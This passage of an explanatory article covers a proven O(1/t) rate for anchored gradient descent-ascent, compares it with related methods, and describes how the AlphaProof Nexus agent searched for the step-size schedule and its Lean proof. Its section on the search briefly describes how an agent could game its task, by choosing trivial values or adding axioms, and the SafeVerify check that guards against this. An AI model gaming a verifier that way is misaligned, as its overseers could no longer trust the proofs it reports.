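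Like Step 2, the 2019 argument in continuous time uses monotonicity to bound the speed of the path, which at time s is at most √γ‖z − z_0‖/s. Like Step 3, it then solves the equation of motion for the gradient. The speed bounds in both proofs fall like 1/s. Under the new schedule, the first t step sizes add up to about 2√t/K, so step t corresponds to time s ≈ 2√t/K. The speed at step t is the length of the move divided by its step size, ‖d_t‖/α_t, and Step 2 bounds this by KE/√t, or about 2E/s.

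The two proofs treat the errors differently. In continuous time, the error from the weakening pull combines with other terms into the derivative of ‖z − z_0‖², so the proof doesn't require showing in advance that the path stays bounded. The new proof needs Step 1 to establish boundedness because it replaces ‖z_0 − z_t‖ by the constant D. The term α_{t+1}²‖G(z_{t+1}) − G(z_t)‖², which comes from moving in straight lines, has no counterpart in continuous time, so K doesn't appear in the continuous bound.

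The 2019 work by Ryu and colleagues also covered discrete time, and all four of its numbered theorems concern discrete algorithms. Its appendix proves the rate for discrete anchored GDA. The proof first shows that the points stay bounded, then that the second difference z_{t+1} − 2z_t + z_{t−1} is small, and then follows the continuous-time calculation with sums in place of integrals. This gives, among other results, a bound of order 1/t on the successive moves, the same order as in the new Step 2. The final rate is slower because the proof then divides by the step size. Dividing moves of order 1/t by steps of order 1/t^p gives a gradient of order 1/t^(1−p).

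So the new proof extends to p = 1/2 the same 1/t rate for the moves that Ryu and colleagues had shown for p above 1/2. The 2019 proof breaks down at p = 1/2 for two reasons. One is the balance between anchor and step that makes 1/2 the border. The other is the way the proof sums its errors. It multiplies errors of order 1/t^(2+2p) by about t² and adds them up. The resulting sum of 1/t^(2p) is finite for p above 1/2, but at p = 1/2 it grows like log t. The 2019 inequality also has a spare contraction term, about −(γ − 1)(1 − p)/t times the squared move, which the proof discards as soon as it is safely negative. The new proof keeps the corresponding surplus, the 0.15, and uses it at every step to absorb that step's error, so no logarithm builds up.

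Ryu and colleagues' convergence proof for noisy gradients takes a different approach that could also have been used here. It follows the resting point as it moves and shows that the algorithm approaches this point faster than the point drifts. They did not use this approach to obtain a rate, but Chen's independent proof of the O(1/t) bound does. The AlphaProof Nexus proof does not use a resting point, and it accounts for the drift only through ε.

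The new proof also gives an explicit constant. The 2019 theorem gives only an O(·) bound, and its proof uses constants it does not compute, including a sum over an unspecified number of early steps before the anchor dominates.

### A run on L = xy

In an example with L = xy, K = 1 and γ = 2, the method starts at (1, 0), at distance 1 from the saddle point. The gradient operator is again (y, −x), and the squared gradient norm is x² + y².

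At t = 0, α_0 = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 and β_0 = 1. The anchor has full weight but no effect, because the point is still at the anchor. The gradient is (0, −1), so the step moves the point to (1, 0.707), further from the saddle point.

At t = 1, α_1 = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 and β_1 = 2/3. The gradient is (0.707, −1), so the gradient step adds (−0.408, 0.577). The pull adds (0, −0.471), which is two thirds of the vector from the current point back to the start. The new point is (0.592, 0.813).

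At t = 2, both α_2 and β_2 are 1/2. The gradient step adds (−0.407, 0.296) and the pull adds (0.204, −0.407), so the next point is (0.389, 0.702).

The table shows more of the run, with the squared gradient norm next to the theorem's bound. For this problem, D is 4.464, E is 178.6 and C is about 35,153.

| t | z_t | ‖G(z_t)‖² | Proved bound C/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | none |
| 1 | (1, 0.707) | 1.5 | 35,153 |
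| 2 | (0.592, 0.813) | 1.011 | 17,577 |
| 3 | (0.389, 0.702) | 0.645 | 11,718 |
| 10 | (0.278, 0.474) | 0.301 | 3,515 |
| 100 | (0.030, 0.196) | 0.0395 | 352 |
| 1,000 | (0.003, 0.063) | 0.0040 | 35 |

The points approach the origin almost along the y-axis, at right angles to the direction of the start. They stay close to the resting point, where the squared gradient norm is about (β_t/α_t)² = 4/(t + 2), so in the long run the squared gradient norm is about 4/t. For other values of γ and K, and other starting distances, the same reasoning gives γ²K²‖z_0 − z*‖²/t. So the theorem has the right power of t for this schedule, and its constant depends correctly on γ, K and the starting distance.

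The bound's numerical factor is loose, which makes the bound nearly 9,000 times the true value. The bound falls below the initial squared gradient norm only after 35,153 steps, while the true value does so by the third step.

### Where the slack enters

Most of the excess comes from the choice of E. Step 2 requires γD(1 + 1/r) ≤ 0.15E. Since r is at least 3 from t = 1 on, 1 + 1/r is at most 4/3, so any E above 8.9γD satisfies the condition. Surina and colleagues use E = 20γD. Using E = 9γD instead reduces E + γD from 21γD to 10γD, and the constant for this run from 35,153 to 7,971.

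One can go further without changing the structure of the proof. On the way to their bound on ε, Cai and Zheng pass through the sharper inequality |ε| ≤ γ/(2r(r + 1)). With it, the condition in Step 2 becomes 0.15E ≥ γD/2, so E can be as small as 3.3γD. The number 1.15 is also lower than it needs to be. For γ = 2, A is at most 1 − 2.5/(r + 1), hence

A² + α_{t+1}²K² ≤ 1 − 4/(r + 1) + 6.25/(r + 1)².

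The right-hand side is at most (1 − 1.5/(r + 1))² whenever r + 1 ≥ 4, which holds for t ≥ 1. So 1.5 can replace 1.15, the surplus rises from 0.15 to 0.5, and E = γD is enough.

The distance bound is also loose. Step 1 guarantees only that the algorithm stays within 4.46 of its start, but in this run it stays within 1. The remaining looseness comes from the triangle inequality in Step 3, which adds a contribution from d_t as large as the one from the pull. On xy the moves shrink like 1/t^1.5, faster than the 1/t that Step 2 guarantees, and their contribution to the gradient fades. After 1,000 steps a move is about 0.00003 long, while the proof allows 0.18.

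| Change, each added to those above it | Constant for this run |
|---|---|
| As published, E = 20γD | 35,153 |
| E = 9γD | 7,971 |
| Sharper bound on ε, E = 3.3γD | 1,497 |
| 1.5 in place of 1.15, E = γD | 319 |
| True distance from the start (1) in place of D (4.46) | 16 |
| Long-run value | 4 |

The reductions down to 319 apply to every problem if γ = 2, with an additional factor of K²‖z_0 − z*‖². The last two rows are specific to xy. The 2019 continuous-time bound, converted into steps of the new schedule, also gives 16/t for xy, but it doesn't include the error from taking discrete steps.

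Cai and Zheng also do not try to make the constant small. They choose E = 12γD. Their version of Step 3 also handles constraints, so it uses E twice and gives (25γDK)², somewhat more than the original (21γDK)². Chen's proof gives a tighter bound. For γ = 4, it is 576 K²‖z_0 − z*‖², compared with about 140,600 K²‖z_0 − z*‖² from the formula of Surina and colleagues.

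## How strong the guarantee is

The new schedule gives anchored GDA a rate of O(1/t) on smooth convex-concave problems, which settles how fast the algorithm converges. The extragradient and optimistic methods already had this rate. Methods that combine anchoring with either of them reach O(1/t²), the best possible rate for methods that use only gradients.

### Extragradient and optimism

In symbols, one step of the extragradient method, with its trial point w_t, is

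w_t = z_t − αG(z_t) and z_{t+1} = z_t − αG(w_t).

On L = Kxy, where GDA spirals outwards, this works out as

z_{t+1} = (1 − α²K²)z_t − αG(z_t).

The GDA step at the end still pushes the point outwards, but the factor in front of z_t pulls it inwards by more. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the saddle point by 1 − α²K² + α⁴K⁴. This is less than 1 for any positive α below 1/K, so α can stay constant at any such value.

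The optimistic method, which L. D. Popov published in 1980, uses an old gradient to find the trial point:

w_t = z_t − αG(w_{t−1}) and z_{t+1} = z_t − αG(w_t).

It needs one new gradient per step, like anchored GDA, and has to store the previous one.

In 2019 Ryu and colleagues proved a bound only for the best iterate of an optimistic method, whose squared gradient norm is at most 289K²‖z_0 − z*‖²/t. The first last-iterate proofs for the two methods, from 2020, assumed that both G and its derivative are Lipschitz. By 2022 several groups had proved an O(1/t) last-iterate rate for both methods without assuming a Lipschitz derivative. Surina and colleagues published the same rate for anchored GDA in 2026.

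The O(1/t) rate describes the worst case, and extragradient can be much faster. On xy with α = 1/2, starting from (1, 0), its squared gradient norm is about 0.00003 after 50 steps, which use 100 gradients. Anchored GDA with the new schedule and γ = 2 is still at 0.04 after 100 gradients. Extragradient does worse on flatter problems of the form kxy, with k smaller than K. With α = 1/(2K) and a start at distance 1, its squared gradient norm after t steps is largest when k is about 2K/√t, where it is about 1.5K²/t. For K = 1 and 100 gradients (t = 50), that is 0.03. Anchored GDA does worst at k = K, where its squared gradient norm is the 0.04 given above. The two methods have similar worst cases on this family, but on any single problem in it extragradient converges exponentially and anchored GDA does not.

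### Methods that combine both ideas

Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, added the anchor to both lines of the extragradient method:

w_t = z_t + β_t(z_0 − z_t) − α_t G(z_t),

z_{t+1} = z_t + β_t(z_0 − z_t) − α_t G(w_t),

with β_t = 1/(t + 2). They called this Extra Anchored Gradient. If the step size starts at 0.618/K and decreases towards 0.437/K by a rule they give, then

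‖G(z_t)‖² ≤ 27K²‖z_0 − z*‖²/((t + 1)(t + 2)).

The continuous-time rate of 1/s² from 2019 helps explain the gain. In anchored GDA the steps have to shrink, so s grows only like √t. The trial step removes the outward spiral, so the step size can stay nearly constant. Then s grows like t, and 1/s² becomes 1/t².

Yoon and Ryu's proof follows a single quantity,

V_t = A_t‖G(z_t)‖² + B_t⟨G(z_t), z_t − z_0⟩,

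where A_t = α_t(t + 1)(t + 2)/2 and B_t = t + 1. They show that V_t never increases. As in the continuous-time proof, monotonicity allows one to replace z_t by z* in the inner product, so

A_t‖G(z_t)‖² ≤ V_0 + B_t‖G(z_t)‖·‖z_0 − z*‖.

Since A_t grows like t² and B_t only like t, the gradient norm is at most of order 1/t. The AlphaProof Nexus proof instead bounds the length of the moves and uses no such quantity.

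Yoon and Ryu also proved that 1/t² is the best possible order. Their lower bound applies to every deterministic method that computes each point by adding a combination of the gradients computed so far to the starting point, including all the methods above. They cite an earlier lower bound by Noah Golowich and co-authors for a narrower class of methods, which apply the same fixed rule at every step. Extragradient belongs to that class, and its 1/t guarantee cannot be improved.

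Later in 2021, Lee and Kim, in *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, reduced the constant from 27 to 4 with a variant called Fast Extragradient. On xy their bound is exact at steps 2, 6, 10 and so on. Their guarantee also extends to some problems that are not convex-concave, such as

−x²/6 + (2√2/3)xy + y²/6,

which is concave in x and convex in y. Anchored GDA diverges on this problem under the new schedule. Each gradient step pushes the point away from the origin by about α_t/3 of its distance, and since β_t shrinks faster than α_t, the pull cannot compensate.

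Extra Anchored Gradient and Fast Extragradient both need two gradients per step, but single-call methods, which need only one, also reach O(1/t²). Tran-Dinh and Luo achieved this in 2021 by anchoring Popov's optimistic method, and a 2022 paper by Cai and Zheng gave an accelerated single-call method for problems with constraints. *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* adds a family called GOMA, which uses different step sizes for the trial point and the actual step. One member has the bound 264K²‖z_0 − z*‖²/(t + 6)². On the function xy, with K = 1 and a start at distance 1, its squared gradient norm approaches 48/(t + 4)². After 100 steps this is about 0.0044, a ninth of the value for anchored GDA with the same number of gradients.

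The table compares last-iterate bounds on the squared gradient norm. Where it gives a constant, the constant multiplies K²‖z_0 − z*‖².

| Method | New gradients per step | Bound after t steps | Year of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | 1 | none; diverges on xy | – |
| Extragradient | 2 | O(1/t) | 2022 |
| Optimistic method | 1 | O(1/t) | 2022 |
| Anchored GDA, old schedule | 1 | O(1/t^(2−2p)), p above 1/2 | 2019 |
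| Anchored GDA, new schedule | 1 | O(1/t) | 2026 (2025 by Chen's account) |
| Extra Anchored Gradient | 2 | 27/((t + 1)(t + 2)) | 2021 |
| Fast Extragradient | 2 | 4/t² | 2021 |
| Anchored Popov method | 1 | O(1/t²) | 2021 |
| GOMA | 1 | 264/(t + 6)² | 2026 |
| Limit for gradient methods | – | order 1/t² | 2021 |

Some papers state these rates for the gradient norm rather than its square, so their O(1/√t) is O(1/t) here. Cai and Zheng's April 2026 paper does this. It describes optimism (in which they include extragradient) and anchoring as two separate remedies for GDA. GDA diverges with neither remedy, converges at O(1/t) with either one, and converges at O(1/t²) with both. Before 2026, the published bound for anchoring alone was slightly weaker than the one for optimism alone. The new theorem shows that anchoring alone achieves the same rate as optimism alone.

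The ranking also depends on the measure of error. On bounded domains, researchers often use the duality gap, which is the total amount the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. The gap at the average of the extragradient iterates shrinks at a rate of O(1/t), and no gradient method has a better rate for this measure.

### Constraints and non-smooth terms

In the theorem of Surina and colleagues, x and y can be any vectors, but many games restrict the players' choices. In rock-paper-scissors, a player's strategy is a list of three probabilities, which must be non-negative and add up to one. Cai and Zheng extended the theorem to such constraints on 15 April 2026, eleven days after the preprint appeared.

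Their version takes the anchored GDA step and then applies a correction:

z_{t+1} = J[z_t − α_t G(z_t) + β_t(z_0 − z_t)].

For a constraint, J moves the point to the nearest allowed one. J can also handle a convex term with a kink, such as |x|, added to L. For |x|, J shifts x towards zero by α_t and stops at zero if x gets there. In general, J is a resolvent, the same construction that lets Halpern's iteration be applied to monotone operators. Here it covers only the constraint or the added term, not G, so J often has a simple formula.

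With constraints, the gradient may not be zero at a solution. For example, the solution to minimizing x subject to x ≥ 1 is x = 1, where the gradient is 1. Cai and Zheng therefore use what they call the tangent residual, which is the size of the part of the gradient that the constraint does not cancel. It is zero at x = 1 in this example, and it equals the gradient norm when there are no constraints.

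Most of the original proof survives because of an auxiliary vector c_{t+1}, a device that Cai and Zheng take from an earlier paper of theirs with Argyris Oikonomou. It is the displacement that J causes, divided by the step size:

c_{t+1} = (point before the correction − z_{t+1})/α_t.

The update then reads

z_{t+1} = z_t − α_t(G(z_t) + c_{t+1}) + β_t(z_0 − z_t),

which looks like anchored GDA without constraints, with G(z_t) + c_{t+1} in place of the gradient. Since J never increases the distance between two points, the inequalities for the distance to the solution and for the length of the moves carry over. Cai and Zheng keep the schedule, the three steps and even the factor 12 in the distance bound.

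The last step needs one addition. G(z_t) belongs to the point before the move and c_{t+1} to the point after it, while the residual needs both at the same point. The Lipschitz property bounds the difference by K times the length of the move, which is small enough not to affect the rate. The squared residual is at most

(25γDK)²/(t − 1 + γ), with the same D as in the original proof.

Constrained versions of Extra Anchored Gradient already achieve O(1/t²), so this rate is not a record either. But the theorem allows J to be the resolvent of any maximally monotone operator, a class that includes more than constraints and convex terms, while the known last-iterate proofs for extragradient cover only part of that class. Both results apply to min-max problems with the usual constraints.

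### A better constant from a similar schedule

The GOMA paper, from June 2026, mentions Surina and colleagues only in passing, but one of its theorems implies a much sharper bound for anchored GDA. The theorem concerns a simplified variant of GOMA that does not use old gradients:

y_t = (1 − β_t)z_t + β_t z_0 and z_{t+1} = y_t − η_t G(y_t),

with β_t = 1/(t + 2) and η_t = 1/(2K√(t + 2)). The squared gradient norm at z_t is at most

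(32/(t + 1) + 22.7/(t + 1)^1.5)·K²‖z_0 − z*‖².

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y_{t+1} = y_t − (1 − β_{t+1})η_t G(y_t) + β_{t+1}(z_0 − y_t).

So the points y_t are those of anchored GDA, with anchor weight 1/(t + 3) and a step size just under 1/(2K√(t + 2)). Since y_t and z_t are about 1/t apart, the gradient at y_t satisfies the same bound up to terms that shrink faster. In the long run, the step and the pull toward the anchor are both about half as large as in the new schedule at γ = 2. Their ratio is the same, so on the function xy the squared gradient norm again approaches 4/t.

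The constant 32 is about a thousand times smaller than the one from Surina and colleagues' formula. It can be reduced to 16 by correcting the end of the proof, which divides an inequality by half of a coefficient and doubles one term too many times. The 2019 continuous-time bound also gives 16 after conversion into steps. The proof uses a quantity much like Yoon and Ryu's V_t.

### Noisy gradients

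In machine learning, gradients are usually noisy because they are estimated from a small random sample of the data. Surina and colleagues give this as a reason to study anchored GDA, writing that noise can make extragradient and optimistic methods unstable, whereas anchoring offers "natural variance reduction and stability in stochastic settings". But their theorem assumes exact gradients, and the preprint contains no experiments.

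A calculation on Kxy shows what noise does under the new schedule. Suppose every gradient comes with independent noise of mean zero and variance σ². Let v_t be the expected squared distance between the noisy run and an exact run from the same start. Then

v_{t+1} = ((1 − β_t)² + α_t²K²)v_t + α_t²σ².

With r = t + γ, the factor in front of v_t is about 1 − (2γ − 1)/r, and the new noise is σ²/(K²r). Both effects shrink like 1/r, so they balance at a fixed level,

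v = σ²/(K²(2γ − 1)).

The noise therefore contributes about σ²/(2γ − 1) to the expected squared gradient norm, however long the algorithm runs. For γ = 2, K = 1 and σ² = 0.01, that is 0.0033. An exact run from distance 1 gets below this level after about 1,200 steps, so in a noisy run, most of the gradient that remains after that point comes from noise. A larger γ reduces the noise contribution but makes the exact part, which is about γ²K²/t, shrink more slowly.

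Extragradient does worse in the same test. Its inward pull on Kxy and the noise it adds per step are both proportional to α², so smaller steps do not help. The expected squared gradient norm stays at or above σ², which is three times the floor of anchored GDA with γ = 2. Surina and colleagues are right that anchoring handles noise better than this standard method, although neither converges.

Optimism has a related difficulty. It relies on the difference between successive gradients, which is small when the steps are small, so noise can easily obscure it. In their 2019 experiments on xy, Ryu and colleagues got convergence only when they tuned two step sizes separately and let them shrink at different speeds. Fast Extragradient is also sensitive to noise. Lee and Kim's analysis requires the variance of the gradient noise to fall like 1/t, because otherwise errors accumulate.

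Anchored GDA does converge with noise if its steps shrink faster. Ryu and colleagues' Theorem 4 uses

α_t = (1 − p)/(t + 1)^p and β_t = (1 − p)γ/(t + 1)^(1−ε),

with p between 1/2 and 1 and a small positive ε. The expected squared distance to a saddle point then goes to zero, even if L has kinks, but the theorem gives no rate. The statement allows any ε below 1/2, but ε also has to be less than 1 − p. Otherwise the pull outweighs the gradient step in the long run, and the points return to the start. Ryu and colleagues believe that ε is needed only for their proof.

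The same calculation on Kxy, with ε = 0, shows why p must be above 1/2. The pull keeps the point away from the solution and contributes about 1/t^(2−2p) to the squared gradient norm, as it does without noise. The noise contributes about 1/t^(2p−1), which shrinks over time only if p is above 1/2.

| p | From the pull | From noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (new schedule) | 1/t | constant | does not vanish |
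| 0.55 | 1/t^0.9 | 1/t^0.1 | 1/t^0.1 |
| 2/3 | 1/t^0.67 | 1/t^0.33 | 1/t^0.33 |
| 3/4 | 1/t^0.5 | 1/t^0.5 | 1/t^0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1/t^0.2 | 1/t^0.8 | 1/t^0.2 |

The choice p = 1/2 is best for exact gradients, but at that value the effect of noise no longer shrinks over time. With noise, p = 3/4 gives the fastest long-run rate, 1/√t. In Ryu and colleagues' experiments, p = 2/3 looked best. A smaller p can work better in a run of limited length because the part of the bound due to the anchor's pull then shrinks faster.

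The GOMA paper proves the rate 1/√t for every monotone, Lipschitz G. It uses the simplified variant with p = 3/4, so this is in effect a theorem about anchored GDA. The theorem allows noise that grows with the gradient. The proof compares a noisy run with an exact one, as in the calculation above, and uses the pull to keep the two close. According to the acknowledgements, ChatGPT found a sign error in an earlier version and proposed this proof strategy. With noise, no method can have a better rate than about 1/t. The methods that reach this rate reduce the noise by periodically computing gradients on large samples.

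The experiments in *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* are less conclusive than the theorem. On xy with Gaussian noise, the simplified variant got closer to the solution than five other methods within 1,000 gradients. But the test used a step size of 0.3√β_t, which corresponds to p = 1/2, not the theorem's 3/4. If β_t was 1/(t + 2), as in the paper's other noisy experiment, the noise leaves a floor of about 0.024 in the squared gradient norm. The pull toward the anchor contributes about 0.022 after 1,000 steps, so the test ended roughly when the floor would begin to show.

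One can also keep the new schedule and average each gradient over a number of samples proportional to t. The noise variance then falls like 1/t, which restores the O(1/t) rate on Kxy. However, the first t steps use a number of samples proportional to t², so the rate is one over the square root of the total number of samples, the same as with p = 3/4.

Anchoring can also help with noise when the variance grows with the distance from some fixed point. *How to Make the Gradient Mapping Small for Constrained Stochastic Min-Max Problems* (September 2026) adds an anchor to a noisy extragradient method and uses the anchor's pull to offset the extra variance. The method solves a series of strongly monotone subproblems. Similar bounds hold for anchored versions of other algorithms.

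## How the system searched for the schedule and the proof together

The researchers gave AlphaProof Nexus a Lean file that left both the schedule and the proof open, so the system had to find a schedule and a matching proof. They used the full-featured agent, the most elaborate of the four versions that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe.

### The starting file

A person first writes the theorem in Lean and puts "sorry" where the proof should be. Two kinds of marker show where the agent may edit the file. EVOLVE-BLOCK markers enclose the parts where it can build the proof and add definitions or lemmas. EVOLVE-VALUE markers enclose an expression in the theorem statement that the agent can replace. The system discards any version of the file that changes anything outside the markers.

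For anchored GDA, the fixed part included the assumptions on G, the update rule and the O(1/t) bound. The team put the schedule between EVOLVE-VALUE markers.

### One episode of work

The agent keeps a pool of proof sketches, which starts with only the file that the person supplied. A sketch is a Lean file that compiles but may still have gaps. Each gap is marked with "sorry" and stands for a smaller goal to prove. A sketch of the eventual proof for anchored GDA might state that the points stay bounded and that the moves shrink like 1/t, derive the theorem from these two claims, and leave the proof of each claim as a gap.

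By default, ten provers work on the pool at the same time. Each prover takes one sketch and opens a conversation with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's large language model. The prompt contains the theorem, the sketch with its plan in ordinary language, and feedback on two other sketches from the pool. The system also adds an instruction at random, such as to break the unsolved goals into smaller ones or to try something completely new. Gemini then edits the file by search and replace. After each edit, the Lean compiler returns error messages, which Gemini uses for the next edit. Each such episode allows at most 90 edits.

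Gemini can also send goals to AlphaProof, an older Google DeepMind system, up to five times per episode. AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs through reinforcement learning and was the first system to reach Mathematical Olympiad level with this approach. It searches through possible sequences of tactics and reports whether a goal is proved, disproved or unresolved. A disproof shows that the sketch relies on something false. AlphaProof typically gets 400 search simulations per goal, which limits the time spent on goals it can't resolve.

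At the end of the episode, the system checks that the file compiles and that the theorem is unchanged. It reuses answers from a shared store for goals it has already settled in other sketches, and sends the remaining gaps to AlphaProof. If AlphaProof closes every gap, a separate program, SafeVerify, compares the result with the original theorem and looks for forbidden axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so an agent that could add its own could prove anything. If some gaps stay open, the system adds the sketch to the pool, along with AlphaProof's feedback on each goal.

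### Ranking unfinished proofs

A search that builds on its earlier attempts needs a way to identify the promising ones. A search for faster code can time each candidate, and AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system from which the full-featured agent takes several components, relies on numerical scores of this kind. Checking whether a proof is complete can't distinguish between the sketches in the pool, because they are all incomplete until the run succeeds. Counting the gaps would not help either, since the starting file has one gap and a nearly finished proof may have five.

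The system therefore uses a second language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to rank sketches seven at a time by the clarity of the strategy, the plausibility of the remaining goals and the novelty of the approach. This model is smaller and faster than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its instructions distinguish gaps that cover routine work from gaps where the main idea should be. In the proof for anchored GDA, the inequality with the number 1.15 would be a routine gap. A sketch that assumed that the moves shrink like 1/t would have left out the main idea.

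The rankings feed into a rating like the Elo rating in chess. The model behind it gives every sketch a hidden strength λ, and the chance that a sketch comes first in a comparison is its λ divided by the sum of all the strengths in that comparison. The system estimates λ from the rankings so far and sets

Elo = 1200 + 400 log₁₀ λ.

A sketch rated 400 points above another is therefore ten times as likely to come first.

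When a prover needs a new sketch to work on, the system takes the 64 with the highest ratings, rescales these ratings to a number q between 0 and 1, and picks the sketch with the largest value of

q + 0.2·√S/(v + 1).

Here v is the number of times the system has already picked this sketch, and S is the total number of picks for all 64. The second term gives a larger boost to sketches that the system has picked less often. Suppose S is 400. The top-rated sketch, with q = 1, scores 1.4 if the system has picked it nine times. A sketch with q = 0.5 and only three picks scores 1.5, so the system picks it next. Once S is above 100, any sketch in the top 64 that the system has not yet picked scores higher than all those it has. The ratings therefore mainly determine which sketches enter the group and how often the system returns to them.

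The run stops as soon as one sketch has no gaps left, so the agent gets no reward for improving a proof that already works. This may explain why the constant in the theorem is so loose. Lean accepts loose bounds as well as sharp ones, and the ranking criteria that Tsoukalas and colleagues list do not include sharpness.

### Changing the schedule when a proof stalls

Tsoukalas and colleagues marked the schedule as open so that the agent could change it whenever a proof attempt stalled. With a fixed schedule, the agent could only have looked for another proof.

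They do not print the schedules that the agent went through, but the finished proof shows how a failed attempt can point to a better schedule. Suppose an agent began with the 2019 formula at p = 1/2 and γ = 2, whose step size does not depend on K. To keep the points bounded, the proof needs the factor 1 − β_t + 1.5α_t²K² to be below 1. With this schedule the factor is

1 + (0.375K² − 1)/(t + 1),

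which is below 1 only if K is less than about 1.63. The goal is false for larger K, so no amount of work on the proof would close the gap. But the formula also shows the remedy. Dividing the step size by K removes K from the factor, which becomes 1 − 0.625/(t + 1), and the goal is then true for every K.

The agent may also change the schedule when the problem is only in the proof. Under the new schedule, the same factor is 1 − (γ − 1.5)/(t + γ), so this argument fails for γ = 1.2. But the algorithm still reaches the full rate with γ = 1.2 on L = Kxy. In the long run, its squared gradient norm there grows with γ², so it is lower with γ = 1.2 than with γ = 2. The agent could look for a sharper inequality, but raising γ is easier. A joint search therefore tends towards schedules that are easy to prove things about, which need not be the fastest.

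If the agent can fill in part of a statement, it could choose a value that makes the theorem trivial. Setting α_t and β_t to zero would keep the algorithm at z_0, making it very easy to prove that the points stay bounded. But the gradient would never shrink either, so the O(1/t) bound, which the agent can't edit, would be false. This doesn't establish that the fixed part of the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended theorem.

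The Lean file for Erdős problem #125 uses the same marker for a much smaller choice. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem asks whether the sums a + b, with a from A and b from B, make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N for all large N. The open value is the answer, True or False, and the agent settled on False.

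With only two options, a guess would be right half the time, and knowing the right value helps little in proving it. The proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 lie very close to powers of 4. Let M be roughly the size of such a pair. Cutting the digits of a and b at this point splits the sum into a top part, which is again a sum of the same kind, and a remainder. The part of the remainder from a is at most about M/2, and the part from b is at most about M/3, so the remainder can take only about five sixths of the M possible values. Extending the range from N to M·N therefore multiplies the share of numbers that are sums by about five sixths or less, and repeating this with ever larger powers drives the share towards zero. The written proof uses a factor of 0.99, another bound that could be much tighter.

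For anchored GDA, the value left open was a pair of formulas, which could be chosen in infinitely many ways. The choice determines whether a proof exists and how hard it is. If a team had fixed the 2019 formula at p = 1/2, it would have asked the agent to prove a false theorem.

### What the people did

According to the April preprint, the AI system discovered the result "autonomously". This describes the search for a solution to a problem that people had prepared. They chose the question and wrote the Lean statement, which fixed the update rule, left the schedule open and set O(1/t) as the target rate. The agent then found the formulas for α_t and β_t and a complete proof in Lean.

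The May paper lists who did which kind of work, but not for each problem. Five authors identified problems and validated the solutions, and seven contributed to the Lean statements. Six wrote the proofs in ordinary language, and a seventh supplied agent-generated drafts. Arun Suggala, the second author of the April preprint, is in the group that identified problems. Anja Surina, its first author, is in the Lean and proof-writing groups. These two probably did much of the human work on anchored GDA, but the list does not confirm it.

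The researchers also wrote the general instructions, which tell Gemini that it is a world-class mathematician, that some of the problems may be open, and that it should not be discouraged. The basic agent's prompt adds the story of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

### What the paper leaves out

The supplement to the May paper has two sentences on anchored GDA, which refer readers to the April preprint for a readable proof and to the Lean file. That file contains the schedule that worked and its proof, but no record of how the agent found them. The paper does not report how many attempts the agent needed, what they cost or which other schedules it tried.

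The Erdős problems give a rough idea of the cost. A successful proof cost a few hundred dollars in language-model fees, plus about 60 dollars for AlphaProof, but these figures varied a lot between problems and even between runs on the same problem. They also exclude the money spent on problems the agent failed to solve. The agent succeeded on about 2.5 percent of the Erdős problems and about 9 percent of the conjectures about integer sequences. The paper gives no success rate for optimization. The anchored GDA result would be much stronger evidence of the system's ability if it was the only question the team tried than if the team tried fifty and solved only this one.

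The AlphaProof Nexus paper also leaves unclear what help the agent had. The prompt template has a slot for background reading, but the paper does not specify what the team put there for this problem. If it was the 2019 paper by Ryu and colleagues, the agent had a schedule to start from and a proof for every p above 1/2. That paper may have been in Gemini's training data anyway. The AlphaProof Nexus paper also does not report whether anyone looked at unfinished sketches and changed the Lean file before another run. Such exchanges did happen in the wider project, and mathematicians who worked with the system reported that even failed attempts helped them understand a problem, because the sketches showed exactly which goals were still open.

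Chen's 2025 dissertation, by Chen's account, already contained the O(1/t) theorem. Outsiders can't check whether Gemini was trained on the dissertation, because Google does not publish the training texts. The agent's proof works differently from the one Chen published, which gives some reason to doubt that the agent copied the dissertation. The schedules do coincide when γ = 4, but two people or programs could easily arrive at the same formulas separately. The 2019 analysis already suggests the powers of t, and the factor 1/K is the standard way to make a step size independent of the scale of the problem.

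### Whether a simpler agent would have been enough

The team chose the full-featured agent for its runs on open problems because simpler agents had done poorly on competition mathematics. Afterwards it tested three simpler versions on the nine solved Erdős problems. In the basic version, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, reads the compiler's messages, writes notes in comments for its next attempt and continues from there. The second version adds AlphaProof to this loop, and the third adds the shared pool and the ranking instead.

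The basic agent also solved all nine problems. To compare costs fairly, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran it 100 times on each problem and sorted the runs into groups of up to ten, since one attempt by the full-featured agent involves ten provers. A group succeeded if any of its runs found a proof, and its cost was the total its runs had spent by then. The paper's main comparison covers six of the problem files. The full-featured agent cost between a fifth and a half as much as the basic agent on #125 and #138, but about twice as much on the other four.

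The test slightly favours the full-featured agent because it includes only the nine problems that agent had already solved. It doesn't show whether the basic agent could have solved any of the other 344. This makes the basic agent's success more impressive. Tsoukalas and colleagues call that success "surprising" and attribute it to better language models and the compiler's feedback.

The choice of language model mattered more than the agent's design. With the smaller Gemini 3.0 Flash or 3.1 Flash-Lite instead of 3.1 Pro, the basic agent solved none of the nine problems in 100 runs each. AlphaProof on its own also solved none. A full-featured agent with a single prover did worse than the basic one, so the pool seems to be useful only when several provers share it.

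The paper reports no such comparison for anchored GDA. The proof is short and splits into a few inequalities, so the basic agent may well have found it, but the costs on the Erdős problems show that outsiders can't reliably predict this. They could run the test, though. As 张 (2026) points out in *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*, the basic version relies mainly on a commercial language model and on Lean, and the paper prints its full prompt. The test would need a model trained before April 2026, since later models may have been trained on the answer.

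## Whether the result is a proof or a construction

The result on anchored GDA contains both a construction and a proof. The construction is the schedule, a pair of formulas that fits on one line. The proof shows that this schedule works on every smooth convex-concave problem with a saddle point. The proof is the more important part, because guessing the schedule would not have settled the question.

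### The two words

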